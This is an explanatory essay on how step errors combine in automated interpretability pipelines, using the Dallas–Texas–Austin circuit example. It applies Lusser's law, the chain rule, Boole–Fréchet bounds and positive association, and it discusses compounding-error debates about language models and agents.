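# Independent and correlated errors in chained interpretability inferences

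## What are the steps of an automated interpretability analysis, and what counts as an error?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network arrives at its outputs. Researchers record the network's activations, which are the numbers its layers pass along as it reads a text. They look for parts of the activations that correspond to recognisable concepts and work out how those parts affect one another. Automated interpretability uses software to do much of this work, especially other language models, which describe the parts and sort them. The process is usually a pipeline, a fixed series of automated steps that ends in a claim about how the model works. Each step uses the results of earlier steps.

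If an analysis has ten steps that are each right 95% of the time, and errors at different steps are independent, all ten steps are right about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). How well this figure describes a real analysis depends on what the steps are, which parts they share, and what counts as an error.

Interpretability researchers often study the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave a version of it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, which answered "Austin". The model could have reached this answer by placing Dallas in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas, or by using a memorised link straight from Dallas to Austin. The claim at issue is that the model first represents Texas and then uses it to reach Austin. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that Haiku does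 this and also uses the direct link in parallel. Two later groups ran automated pipelines on the same prompt with Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google: Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, and Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*.

Researchers chain steps because no single step turns activations into a sentence about Texas. A single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things, so they first find better units, then connect them, then describe what they mean. They automate these steps because there are so many units. According to Birardi and Paulo, one graph for a short factual prompt in Gemma-2-2B routinely contains 600 to 5,000 of them, and an experienced reader needs about two hours to interpret it. Patel and colleagues estimate that the manual work takes one to two researcher-hours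 per graph, while their pipeline costs about five cents on a prompt like the Dallas one. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes software that finds thousands of behaviours and traces the mechanisms behind them. At one to two hours each, annotating those by hand would take thousands of hours.

### From activations to a graph

The first step of the pipeline is to train a dictionary, a set of directions into which the model's activations can be split, on a large store of activations from ordinary text. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, write the dictionary as two formulas. An encoder turns an activation vector h into z = f(Wh + b), where f outputs no negative values, and a decoder turns z back into an estimate, Dz + c. Each entry of z is a feature, and the matching column of D is its direction. Training favors estimates close to the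 target and keeps most entries of z at zero, so each feature is active on only some inputs.

The two main kinds of dictionary are named for what their decoders estimate. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the same activations it took in. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP layer, the part of the network that processes information at each word separately, and predicts that layer's output. A cross-layer transcoder also helps predict the outputs of later MLP layers. Graph builders favour transcoders because replacing the MLP's complicated calculation with a transcoder makes it easy to compute one feature's influence on another. Patel and colleagues used a separate transcoder for each layer of Gemma, and Birardi and Paulo used a cross-layer transcoder with about 2.5 million features.

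No dictionary reconstructs the activations exactly, and the remainder goes into an error term. It is more serious when the dictionary lacks a feature that the computation needs or splits a concept into narrow features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no single feature active on all twelve. The Dallas claim would be damaged if the dictionary had no usable feature for Texas.

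The next step uses one prompt, the model and the dictionary to build an attribution graph, which shows the estimated influences between features from the prompt to the model's output. Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLP layers with the dictionary, hold the attention patterns (which govern how information moves between words) at their values on that prompt, and add the reconstruction error back as extra nodes that nobody can interpret. In this modified model, the edge from one feature to another is the source's activation times a fixed weight, and the edges into a feature add up to the signal that determines whether it activates.

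The full graph is too big to read, so the software prunes it. It scales the edges into each node so that they sum to one, puts them in a matrix A, and computes A + A² + A³ + …, which gives each node's influence on the output along paths of every length. Then it discards the nodes and edges with little influence. With the default settings of Ameisen and colleagues, this removes about nine nodes in ten and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. The size of the pruned graph depends a good deal on the settings. Patel and colleagues pruned their Dallas graph to 42 features, while Birardi and Paulo, using a different dictionary and threshold, kept 1,182.

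Pruning can remove the only Texas feature, which is clearly an error. An edge can also be misleading even if it was calculated correctly. The frozen copy is built to match the model's output on this prompt, so the match is no evidence that both reach "Austin" in the same way. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph doesn't show why information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence.

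### From a graph to labels and groups

The explainer is a language model that writes a short description of each feature, which until then is identified only by a number. Patel and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and gave it the prompt, five texts on which the feature is strongly active, and the output words that the feature most promotes and suppresses. The texts came from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores such examples. For the Dallas graph, the explainer produced labels such as "Texas (state)", "Dallas (city)" and "say capital city", where "say" marks a feature that pushes the model towards producing a word. It also produced "capital (economics)" for a feature that responds to "capital" in passages about finance.

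Wrong labels can look very natural. Birardi and Paulo describe a feature in the Dallas graph that peaks on the word "is". From that prompt alone, it looks like a detector of "is". Over five further prompts, its peaks fell on "is", "the" and "as", and they interpreted it as a feature that promotes the word "capital", which tended to come next. Human readers make the same kind of mistake. Ameisen and colleagues at first labeled a feature as representing sums that end in 5, because fives often followed it in the example texts, when it was actually for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9.

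Many pipelines therefore add a scorer, a language model that grades a label by using it to predict where the feature is active. In the version that Patel and colleagues used, the scorer reads a label and ten snippets of text, five of which activate the feature, and has to pick those five. Random guessing finds half of them on average. A good score means the label separates this feature's texts from those of other features, but the label can still miss the feature's role on the Dallas prompt.

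The next step is to group features into supernodes, which the analyst treats as single concepts, because dictionaries split a concept into several features. GPT-5 mini received the labels of the 50 most influential features, the prompt and Gemma's three most likely next words, and proposed named groups. It then assigned the remaining features in batches, and a final pass merged duplicates and moved features that were clearly out of place. The typical wrong output is a misplaced feature, such as the finance sense of "capital" in the group for seats of government. A Dallas feature in the Texas group would be worse, because suppressing "Texas" would also suppress Dallas, and the experiment meant to check the Texas step would no longer isolate it.

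The criteria for a correct grouping are less clear than those for a correct label. Lindsey and colleagues put a feature that responds to Texas law and government in their Texas group. They argue that its legal side has no bearing on this prompt, though it might be the side that matters on another prompt. So the same assignment can be right for one claim and wrong for another. The two Dallas annotations that Birardi and Paulo compare also differ greatly in size. Their rule-based software grouped 458 features into eight supernodes, while a person grouped 21 features into five.

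These two steps can be reversed. The pipeline in *ADAG* (2026) forms the supernodes first, then has the explainer describe each one from the input words that drive it and the output words it promotes. Grouping mistakes then carry over into the descriptions, rather than the other way around.

### From groups to a claim

The fifth step turns the grouped graph into a sentence, such as "Dallas features activate Texas features, which promote 'Austin' together with features for 'capital'". A sentence can be wrong even if every group is right. For example, "the model reaches Austin only through Texas" is false of Haiku, because Lindsey and colleagues also found direct positive edges from Dallas features to Austin features.

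Because the graph describes a stand-in for the model, Lindsey and colleagues treated the sentence as a hypothesis and tested it on the model itself. Pushing the Dallas features to a negative multiple of their usual value lowered the activity of the Texas features and left the "say a capital" group largely unaffected. Replacing the Texas features with California features, taken from a parallel prompt about Oakland, changed the answer to Sacramento. This is good evidence for the Texas step, especially the changed answer. Some of the effects on other features agree with the graph automatically because of how the intervention works, so they say they give most weight to the model's actual outputs.

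The last step is generalisation, which often happens outside the software, when a reader extends a claim about one prompt to a wider set of prompts. The input is a mechanism for one sentence about Dallas. The output might be a claim that the model finds every state capital by first identifying the state, or that it answers every two-fact question by first finding the intermediate fact. An error is a claim that holds for the Dallas prompt but fails for another prompt it covers.

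### Parts that several steps use

Drawn as a list, the steps look separate, but they reuse a few components. In the pipeline of Patel and colleagues the overlap looks like this:

| Step or check | Dictionary | Activating examples | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build and prune the graph | supplies every feature | no part | no part |
| Describe features | fixes which features there are to describe | five texts per feature | writes the labels |
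| Group into supernodes | fixes which features there are to group | enter through the labels | forms, fills and refines the groups |
| Score labels and groups | fixes which features the scorer compares | supply the texts to match | acts as the main judge |
| Test by suppressing a group | supplies the directions to suppress | enter through the choice of group | enters through the choice of group |

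Each column is a possible common cause, a single fault that makes several steps or checks fail together. For example, if the dictionary has no feature for Texas, the graph has no Texas node, the explainer has nothing to label "Texas", the grouping has no Texas group, and the test has nothing to suppress. Counting errors step by step would give four failures, though all four come from the missing feature.

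The activating examples can cause similar errors. Suppose the top texts for a Texas feature all happen to be newspaper stories about Dallas. The explainer writes "Dallas", the grouping step uses that label, and the scorer, which draws on the same kind of text, marks the label as good. Ameisen and colleagues report a similar problem in practice. They had trouble telling features that respond to only a few inputs from features that merely seemed to because those inputs were common in their data. The language model could also cause linked errors by consistently misreading a word. If GPT-5 mini took "capital" to mean a seat of government wherever it appeared, it could write the wrong label, put the feature in the wrong group and then approve both.

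### Four ways to say how reliable the analysis is

Step reliability is the probability that one step's output is correct, given a stated set of cases and a stated meaning of "correct". For example, we can measure the grouping step on the 100 prompts about capitals that Patel and colleagues wrote, counting an output as correct if it has a supernode for the middle concept (Texas, in the Dallas prompt). The pipeline produced such a supernode on 97 prompts, so the step reliability is 97%. In one of the other three, the pruned graph had no suitable feature to group.

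Clean-input reliability is a step's reliability when everything it receives from earlier steps is correct. If only the prompt with the deficient graph has a faulty input, clean-input reliability is 97 out of 99, or about 98%. Let q be the probability that the inputs are correct, c the clean-input reliability, and w the reliability when some input is faulty. Step reliability is then qc + (1 − q)w, which here gives 0.99 × 97/99 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.97. The gap between clean-input and step reliability is small partly because the criterion is lenient and depends only on the middle supernode. The deficient graph may also not be a mistake, if Gemma does not represent the middle concept on that prompt.

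Chain reliability is the probability that every step is correct. On the Dallas prompt, the dictionary must contain the needed features, pruning must keep them, and the labels, groups and stated mechanism must all be right. How strict this standard is depends on how finely errors are counted. If the labelling step counts as correct only when all 42 labels are right, and each label independently has a 95% chance of being right, the step succeeds about 12% of the time.

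Conclusion reliability is the probability that the final claim is true, whether or not every step was correct. It can be much higher than chain reliability. Suppose the explainer mislabels the "say capital" feature as "is". GPT-5 mini is instructed to leave grammatical features ungrouped, so the "say capital" group loses a member. The Texas group doesn't change, and the claim that the model goes through Texas is still true. Chain reliability counts this analysis as a failure because one step was wrong. Such cases are probably common, since Ameisen and colleagues say that even imperfect labels let them find significant structure in their graphs. As an invented example, if every step is right in 60 of 100 analyses, and the claim also holds in 30 of the other 40, chain reliability is 60% and conclusion reliability is 90%.

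Conclusion reliability can also be lower than chain reliability when the chain supports only the stated mechanism and the conclusion claims more. For example, someone could get every step right on the Dallas prompt and then conclude that language models answer questions of this form by combining two facts they know. *ImplicitHop* (2026) reports tests of three much larger models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, on questions that required recalling two facts without writing out any reasoning. The models got 37 to 64% right although they knew every fact involved. So the general claim fails for these models on a large share of questions, even though the Dallas analysis contains no mistakes.

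The narrower claim that a model uses the middle concept to reach its answer whenever it is present is also doubtful. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews earlier studies which found that models often retrieve the middle entity correctly but then don't use it in their higher layers. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) treats as an open question whether models split multi-hop questions into single facts at all or store the combined relation whole.

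In Gemma, Birardi and Paulo tried to redirect answers by swapping one group of features for another, as in the California experiment. They succeeded on 72.8% of pairs of US states, 77.8% of pairs in a set about books and their authors, 41.7% in a set about products and company founders, and 18.9% in a set about paintings and painters. The low rate for paintings doesn't prove that the mechanism differs there, because the swap can fail for other reasons. Some state capitals were also hard to steer towards, probably because Gemma gave them little probability to begin with. But someone who had seen only the results for capitals would have expected a much higher success rate on paintings.

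The cleanest demonstration comes from an artificial task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). The task has two kinds of prompt, which differ in a single cue word at the start. The cue determines whether a model must copy its answer from the prompt or look it up in a table it memorised in training. In six models trained on this task, the mechanism found on one sample of prompts carried over almost perfectly to other prompts with the same cue. On prompts with the other cue, its accuracy was about 58%, while guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%. The researchers built the task to have two routes, so the results don't show how often real prompts behave this way.

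## What does multiplying the reliabilities of the steps assume?

The arithmetic that turns ten steps at 95% into a 60% chance of a flawless analysis comes from rocket engineering, where it goes by the name of Lusser's law. It applies to a series system, meaning one that works only if all of its parts work, and it makes the system's reliability the product of the reliabilities of the parts:

R = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ

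With twenty steps instead of ten, each at 0.95, the product falls to 0.36. By the same formula, for a ten-step analysis to be right 95% of the time, each step has to be right about 99.5% of the time.

Robert Lusser, a German engineer, worked on the V-1 flying bomb in the Second World War. *A brief history of reliability* (Høyland and Rausand, 1994) recounts that the first ten V-1s all exploded on the launching pad or came down too soon, in the English Channel, even though the team had tried to use high-quality parts. The product law explained how good parts could make such an unreliable machine. American missile designers made the same calculation. *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems* (Carhart, 1952) calculates that a missile with 50 components in series, each 99% reliable, works 60% of the time, and one with 300 such components 5% of the time.

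According to The American Spectator's *Lusser's Law*, Lusser told a reporter in the mid-1950s that people could never go to the Moon, because too much could go wrong. The first landing took place in 1969. His multiplication was fine, but the accuracy of a product of reliabilities depends on the accuracy of the individual figures and on the assumption that every part has to work.

The law also requires that failures be independent, meaning that knowing one part worked does not change the probability that any other part works. Valves from the same bad batch violate this condition, and an interpretability pipeline might too if one language model both writes the labels and sorts them into groups. If the dependence is unknown, the individual reliabilities give only a range for the reliability of the chain. Another version of the product does not require independence.

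### The exact version of the rule

Write A₁ for "the output of step 1 is correct", A₂ for the same statement about step 2, and so on. The definition of conditional probability gives

P(A₁ and A₂) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁)

where the bar means "given that". Now treat "steps 1 and 2 are both right" as a single event and use the definition again to bring in step 3, then step 4, up to the last step. The result is the chain rule:

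P(all steps right) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁, A₂) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁)

The derivation uses only the definition of conditional probability, so it holds however the errors are related. Lusser's law is the special case in which knowing the outcomes of earlier steps doesn't change the probability for the next step, so P(A₂ | A₁) = P(A₂).

Each factor in the chain rule is the probability that a step is right given that every earlier step was right. The step then receives only correct inputs, so the factor is its clean-input reliability, and the product of these factors is exactly the chain reliability. If ten steps each have a clean-input reliability of 95%, all ten are right about 60% of the time, even if they share a dictionary and a language model, because the factors already account for any dependence between the steps.

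Multiplying the steps' reliabilities can give the wrong answer if they are measured by running the whole pipeline and recording how often each step was right. This is the natural way to evaluate a pipeline, but it tests each step on the pipeline's own inputs, some of which are wrong. Suppose the labels are right in 90% of analyses, and the grouping step is right 95% of the time when the labels are right and 20% of the time when they are wrong. Both steps are right in 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of analyses. Checked across all the finished analyses, the groups are right 87.5% of the time (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20). Multiplying that by the 90% for labels gives 78.8%, which is too low because it counts the labelling errors twice, once in the 90% and again through the groups they made wrong.

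Let q be the probability that the inputs are correct, c the later step's reliability on correct inputs, and w its reliability on faulty ones. The product then falls short by q(1 − q)(c − w). This gap is small if the earlier step rarely fails or if the later step is almost as reliable on faulty inputs. It is about one percentage point for the prompts about capitals on which Patel and colleagues tested their pipeline, because at most one graph in a hundred was deficient.

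Multiplying reliabilities measured on the pipeline's own inputs can greatly underestimate the reliability of a long chain. Suppose each of ten steps is right 95% of the time when its input is correct and never right when its input is wrong. On the pipeline's own inputs, step 1 is right 95% of the time, step 2 is right 0.95² of the time, and step 10 is right 0.95¹⁰ of the time, or about 60%. The figure for step 10 is already the reliability of the whole chain, but multiplying all ten figures gives 0.95⁵⁵, or about 6%.

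### Fatal errors, partial errors and borrowed figures

The chain rule gives the probability that every step is right. This is the probability that the conclusion is true only if we assume that any wrong step makes the conclusion false. The matching assumption for missiles, that any failed part makes the missile fail, is often reasonable. Carhart contrasts missiles with piloted aircraft, which carry standby components and a copilot, so that one failure need not bring the plane down. He calculates that if a missile's guidance system works 75% of the time, adding a second one that takes over when the first fails raises this to 94%, because both fail only 1/4 × 1/4 of the time.

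Evidence about a language model can have the same structure. To test the claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku goes through Texas, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features and saw the Texas features weaken. They also replaced the Texas features with California ones and saw the answer change. If either result is enough to support the claim, a mistake in one experiment still leaves the other as support. But the 94% also assumes that the two guidance systems fail independently, since Carhart multiplied their failure rates. If a single fault disables both systems whenever it disables one, the standby adds nothing and the figure stays at 75%. Both Haiku experiments rely on the same group of Texas features, which the first measures and the second replaces, so a badly chosen group could spoil both.

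Multiplying the reliabilities also assumes that each step is either right or wrong. Carhart's example is a rocket motor, which counts as working if its thrust stays within set limits for the required time. Narrower limits make the same motor less reliable. Even if the limits look sensible for each component separately, marginal failures in several components may together cause the missile to fail. Similarly, whether a Texas group with nine good features and one Dallas feature counts as correct depends on the standard. Even if it does, the Dallas feature may disrupt the next step.

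The chain rule is exact under any standard of correctness, as long as the same standard applies throughout. If a group counts as correct whenever it contains some Texas features, we need to measure the next step's reliability on groups that meet that standard. Testing the next step on groups that an expert has tidied up would overestimate its reliability and make the product too high.

Finally, multiplying the reliabilities assumes that each one was measured on the kind of case to which we apply it. Carhart puts the V-2 rocket's reliability in German combat use at 75 to 80%. After the war, American teams fired 68 captured V-2s, and 32 (47%) succeeded. An engineer who had used the German figure for the American launches would have badly overestimated their reliability. In interpretability, a success rate from prompts about state capitals may not carry over to prompts about paintings, as Birardi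 and Paulo found when they tried to redirect Gemma's answers.

A less obvious mismatch arises when researchers test a step in isolation by giving it hand-corrected inputs on every case. The chain rule uses the step's reliability on only the cases that the earlier steps got right, and those may be easier. For example, a test set might have 80 easy prompts and 20 hard ones. Labelling succeeds on all the easy prompts and half the hard ones, and so does grouping when it gets correct labels. Each step scores 90% in isolation, and the product is 81%. In the pipeline, 90 prompts reach the grouping step with correct labels, 80 easy and 10 hard. If the two steps' successes on hard prompts are independent, grouping is right on 85 of those 90. The chain's reliability is therefore 85%, and the correct factor for the grouping step is 85/90, or about 94%.

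### Why description scores can't go into the product

The easiest numbers to get from an automated pipeline are the scores for feature descriptions. They often lie between 0 and 1 and look like reliabilities. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) defines the common ones. For a simulation score, a language model reads the description and predicts how active the feature is on each token (a word or piece of a word). The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 as chance. For a detection score, the language model sorts whole passages into those that activate the feature and those that don't. The score is an AUC (area under the curve), which is roughly the probability that a randomly chosen activating passage ranks above a randomly chosen non-activating one, with 0.5 as chance.

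The detection score is a kind of probability, but it concerns a pair of passages, not whether the description is correct. Multiplying ten detection scores of 0.9 gives 0.35, but this is not the probability that all ten descriptions are correct. A useless description scores 0.5, so it would enter the product as if it had an even chance of being true. Simulation scores can also be negative, so two descriptions that predict their features backwards, with scores of −0.5 each, would give a positive product of 0.25.

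A wrong description can also score highly. Ameisen and colleagues' first label for their addition feature, sums that end in 5, was mistaken but might well predict many of the passages where the feature is active. A correct description can score poorly if it is too brief for the scorer to apply.

Researchers could turn scores into reliabilities by checking them against a separate standard. They might take 100 descriptions that scored about 0.9, suppress each feature in the model, and count how often the effect matches the description. If it matches for 70, 70% is a usable estimate of reliability for descriptions with that score, on similar features and by that standard. Van der Ben and colleagues instead studied whether the scores are consistent, which they describe as a precondition for asking whether the scores measure interpretability. They found that the scores depend heavily on such things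 as which passages the scorer sees.

### The same formula applied to language models' own output

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the same multiplication in a better-known argument that language models which write one token at a time can't be reliable over long outputs. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. At an error rate of 1%, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he still described such models as "doomed" in September 2025.

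Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and says the argument assumes a constant error rate, independent errors, and no recovery from an error. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

Allowing for recovery changes the result most. Miranda proposes a model in which an answer moves between being on track and off track, with some chance of returning at each step, but reports no measurements. Suppose an on-track answer has a 1% chance of going off track at each step, and an off-track answer has a 10% chance of returning. As the output gets longer, the chance that the answer is on track settles at about 91% (0.10/0.11), while the chance that it never went off track still falls toward zero. LeCun's formula is about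 chain reliability, but most users of a long answer care about something closer to conclusion reliability.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object to counting every token as a step. They cite evidence that only about 5 to 10% of tokens, the key tokens, depend on distant context, and suggest that errors on the rest become negligible. If a 1,000-token answer has 90 key tokens with a 1% error rate on each, the chance of success is 40%, compared with 0.004% if all 1,000 tokens had that error rate. The decay is much slower but still exponential. To avoid exponential decay, they need the number of key tokens to grow more slowly than the text does. This is a hypothesis, and it is in tension with their claim that the share of key tokens is stable. They say they haven't fitted the model to data.

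The version of the argument about AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many actions, was based on data from the start. METR, which evaluates AI systems, gave agents a suite of mostly technical tasks and recorded how success falls as tasks take a person longer to complete. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a constant failure rate per human-minute fits these results fairly well. Each agent then has a half-life, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. He suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, as in Lusser's law.

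The model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon, the length of the longest tasks it completes 80% of the time, is about a third of its 50% horizon (ln 0.8/ln 0.5 = 0.32). Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon was 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been 19 minutes. It was 15, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that 80% horizons are generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, rather than three times.

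Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve in which the failure rate can rise or fall during a task. The best fit for every model had a falling rate. This would mean that agents that survive the early part of a task are less likely to fail later on, whereas compounding errors would make them more likely to fail.

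I find the next step in the dispute the most useful for interpretability, because it concerns a mistake anyone with pooled data could make.

Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose half of them have a constant 1% chance of failure per minute and the other half a constant 10%. The average failure rate starts at 5.5% per minute. After 30 minutes, nearly all the attempts at hard tasks have failed, so the average among the remaining attempts is about 1.5%, even though the rate for each task has not changed.

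Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves like METR's can't rule this out, or even rule out a failure rate that rises within each task. Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative. If the failure rate is constant, two attempts at a one-hour task both succeed as often as one attempt at a two-hour task. If the rate rises during a task, the two-hour attempt succeeds less often. Zhao found no model in METR's data with clear evidence of a falling rate. For the five strongest models in the older release, the results pointed to a rate that is neither constant nor falling. The evidence from the newer release is less clear, and the result disappears if only tasks that people were timed on are included. This all assumes that a long task behaves like a short one that goes on for longer, which the data can't confirm.

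Experiments that control the number of steps avoid some of these problems. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) starts from the same pᵗ formula but reports that step accuracy isn't constant in practice and that models sometimes correct themselves. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025), errors on repetitive tasks accumulated faster than they would if they were independent, and the models' accuracy dropped sharply long before the tasks filled their context windows.

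Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine mostly older models on synthetic tasks with up to 32 dependent steps. A constant success rate per step fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, but some of the exceptions departed from it sharply. On a task that required following a hidden chain of links, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time with eight steps but only 13% with sixteen, where a constant rate predicts 76%.

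Mittal also found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last third, and took this as a sign that the failure rate rises. But the drop may come from earlier errors, since Mittal's agents rarely recovered from them and later steps more often started from a wrong state. Accuracy would then fall even if the chance of a first error stayed the same throughout, as accuracy does in the ten-step pipeline whose last step is right only 60% of the time. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need the accuracy of late steps in runs with no earlier mistakes.

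## How unreliable can the conclusion be if the dependence between steps is unknown?

The chain rule uses each step's reliability on clean inputs, which takes work to measure because someone has to pick out the analyses with no errors in earlier steps. An ordinary evaluation gives only each step's reliability over all analyses, not which errors occurred in the same analysis. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes automated interpretation as a set of dependent modules. The score for a description depends partly on how well the dictionary split up the activations, so a researcher can't tell from a low score whether the dictionary or the explainer was at fault.

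If we know how reliable each step is but nothing about how the errors are related, the reliability of the chain has a lowest and a highest possible value.

### Errors that never coincide and errors that always do

Write E₁ for "step 1 is wrong" and e₁ for the probability of that, and likewise for the other steps. If we add up all the error rates, we count each faulty analysis at least once, and we count an analysis with three wrong steps three times. The sum is therefore at least as large as the share of faulty analyses, and one minus the sum is a floor under chain reliability. The ceiling is simpler. An analysis in which every step is right is also one in which the weakest step is right, so chain reliability can't exceed the weakest step's reliability. Together:

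max(0, 1 − (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)) ≤ chain reliability ≤ min(R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ)

These are the Boole–Fréchet bounds. In *Bounds for the probability of a union*, a survey for a Nordic reactor safety project, Platz (1982) credits George Boole with deriving them and Maurice Fréchet with proving that they are the tightest possible given only the individual probabilities.

If ten steps are each 95% reliable, the share of analyses with at least one error can be as low as 5% or as high as 50%, depending on how the errors overlap. Consider 100 analyses that use a ten-step pipeline, with each step wrong in five of them. If step 1 is wrong in analyses 1 to 5, step 2 in analyses 6 to 10, and so on, the errors never coincide and 50 analyses contain an error. If all ten steps are wrong in the same five analyses, the other 95 have no errors. An evaluator who checked each step separately would see no difference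 between the two cases, because each step is 95% reliable in both.

| Number of steps, each 95% reliable | Floor | Product | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.95 |

Multiplying the steps' reliabilities gives the reliability of the conclusion if the errors are independent. If they are not, the true value can be higher or lower. With twenty steps that each fail in five of 100 analyses, it can be as low as zero, because each step could fail in a different five, leaving no analysis without an error.

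The earlier ten-step pipeline that never recovers from a wrong input is at the ceiling. Its chain reliability is 60%, the same as the reliability of its last step, while the product of the measured reliabilities is 6%. Its floor is zero because the error rates add up to about 2.4, which is more than 1.

The gap between the floor and the product is small when the steps are very reliable. Ten steps at 99% have a floor of 0.90 and a product of 0.904. To guarantee a chain reliability of 95% under any dependence, ten steps need an average error rate of 0.5%, which is almost exactly what Lusser's law requires. Not knowing the dependence therefore matters very little when steps are this reliable, but it matters a great deal at 95% per step.

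The floor is also sensitive to mistakes in the error rates themselves. If researchers estimate a 5% error rate for each of ten steps and the true rate is 8%, the floor drops from 50% to 20%, while the product drops from 60% to 43%. Mistakes like this are easy to make. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), researchers built an agent that designs experiments to find out what a model's components do, and compared its explanations with those of human experts on six tasks from the literature. The agent looked competitive, but some of the expert explanations were subjective or incomplete, and the language model could have remembered published findings or guessed them. An incomplete expert explanation can make a correct output look wrong, while a remembered finding makes the agent look better than it would be on a model nobody has studied.

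An unmeasured step is worse still, because its error rate could be anything, which makes the floor zero. In Patel and colleagues' pipeline, the grouping step's 97% caps the chain's reliability on the same prompts, but the floor is still zero because their scores for the labels aren't error rates. *ADAG* has a metric for each step of the interpretation, which its developers use to check that their design choices beat the alternatives. That only requires the metrics to rank designs correctly, but we need each step's error rate to compute the sum.

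### Counting each failure once

Some evaluations report how much each part of a pipeline contributed to its failures, but these shares are not step error rates. For *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), researchers read 100 descriptions that a language model judge had scored zero and traced each zero to a source. They attributed 43.5% to poor reference labels from an older automated pipeline, 27% to the explainer, 18% to features that are active too rarely to characterise, and 11% to the judge.

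The shares add up to about 100% because each failure got one source, so the total doesn't show that errors never coincide. An explainer can write a bad description of a feature whose reference label is also bad, but the tally counts only one of the two faults. Kim and colleagues sort features in stages, which has a similar effect. Their first stage removes pairs of features that split one concept arbitrarily, so the descriptions of those features never reach the later stage that would detect faults in them.

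A tally of this kind can still give the reliability of the whole chain without any assumption about dependence. It would have to cover every analysis, including the successful ones, and record only the first step that went wrong in each. Each faulty analysis is then counted once, so the recorded shares add up to the probability that at least one step is wrong. Neither of these two evaluations does this, because the first covers only descriptions that scored zero and the second sorts features rather than whole analyses.

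### When the product is a safe lower estimate

In many pipelines, errors probably tend to occur together, since a bad input causes problems at every later step. If so, multiplying the steps' reliabilities should underestimate the reliability of the conclusion. *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application* (Esary, Proschan and Walkup, 1966) gives a condition that guarantees this.

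Each step has the value 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose F and G are two summaries of the results that never go down when a step changes from wrong to right. For example, F might be the number of correct steps, and G might be 1 if the first three steps are all right and 0 otherwise. The steps are positively associated (Esary and colleagues just say "associated") if, for every such pair, the average of F × G is at least the product of their averages. This means that no two such summaries are negatively correlated.

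The result for the product takes two lines. Let F be the value of step 1, and let G be 1 if steps 2 to n are all right. The condition gives

P(all steps right) ≥ P(step 1 right) × P(steps 2 to n all right)

Repeating this for step 2, step 3 and so on gives P(all steps right) ≥ R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ. So under positive association, ten steps at 95% have a chain reliability between 0.60 and 0.95 instead of between 0.50 and 0.95. For twenty such steps, the lower bound rises from 0 to 0.36.

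The same theorem also limits how much backups can help, because it implies that the probability that all the parts fail together is at least the product of their failure rates. Carhart's 94% for a missile with a standby guidance system is then the best the standby can achieve.

Esary and colleagues show that two steps are positively associated if they succeed together at least as often as independence would predict. With three or more steps, checking every pair this way isn't enough to establish positive association. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 analyses with a ten-step pipeline, each step is the only one wrong in 475 analyses, and all ten are wrong in another 25. Each step is therefore wrong in 500 analyses, or 5%. Any two steps are wrong together in 25 analyses, which is 5% of 5%, so every pair is exactly independent. But 4,775 analyses contain an error, so chain reliability is 52%,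 below the 60% obtained by multiplying the ten steps' reliabilities.

Ramachandra and Natarajan (2020), in *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence*, prove that if the steps are independent in pairs, the lowest possible probability that they are all correct is exactly 0.5225 in this example. They also show that pairwise independence lowers the upper bound on the probability of at least one error by at most a quarter, compared with knowing nothing about dependence. Multiplying the steps' probabilities is therefore a mistake even if a researcher has tested all 45 pairs and correctly found no correlation in any of them.

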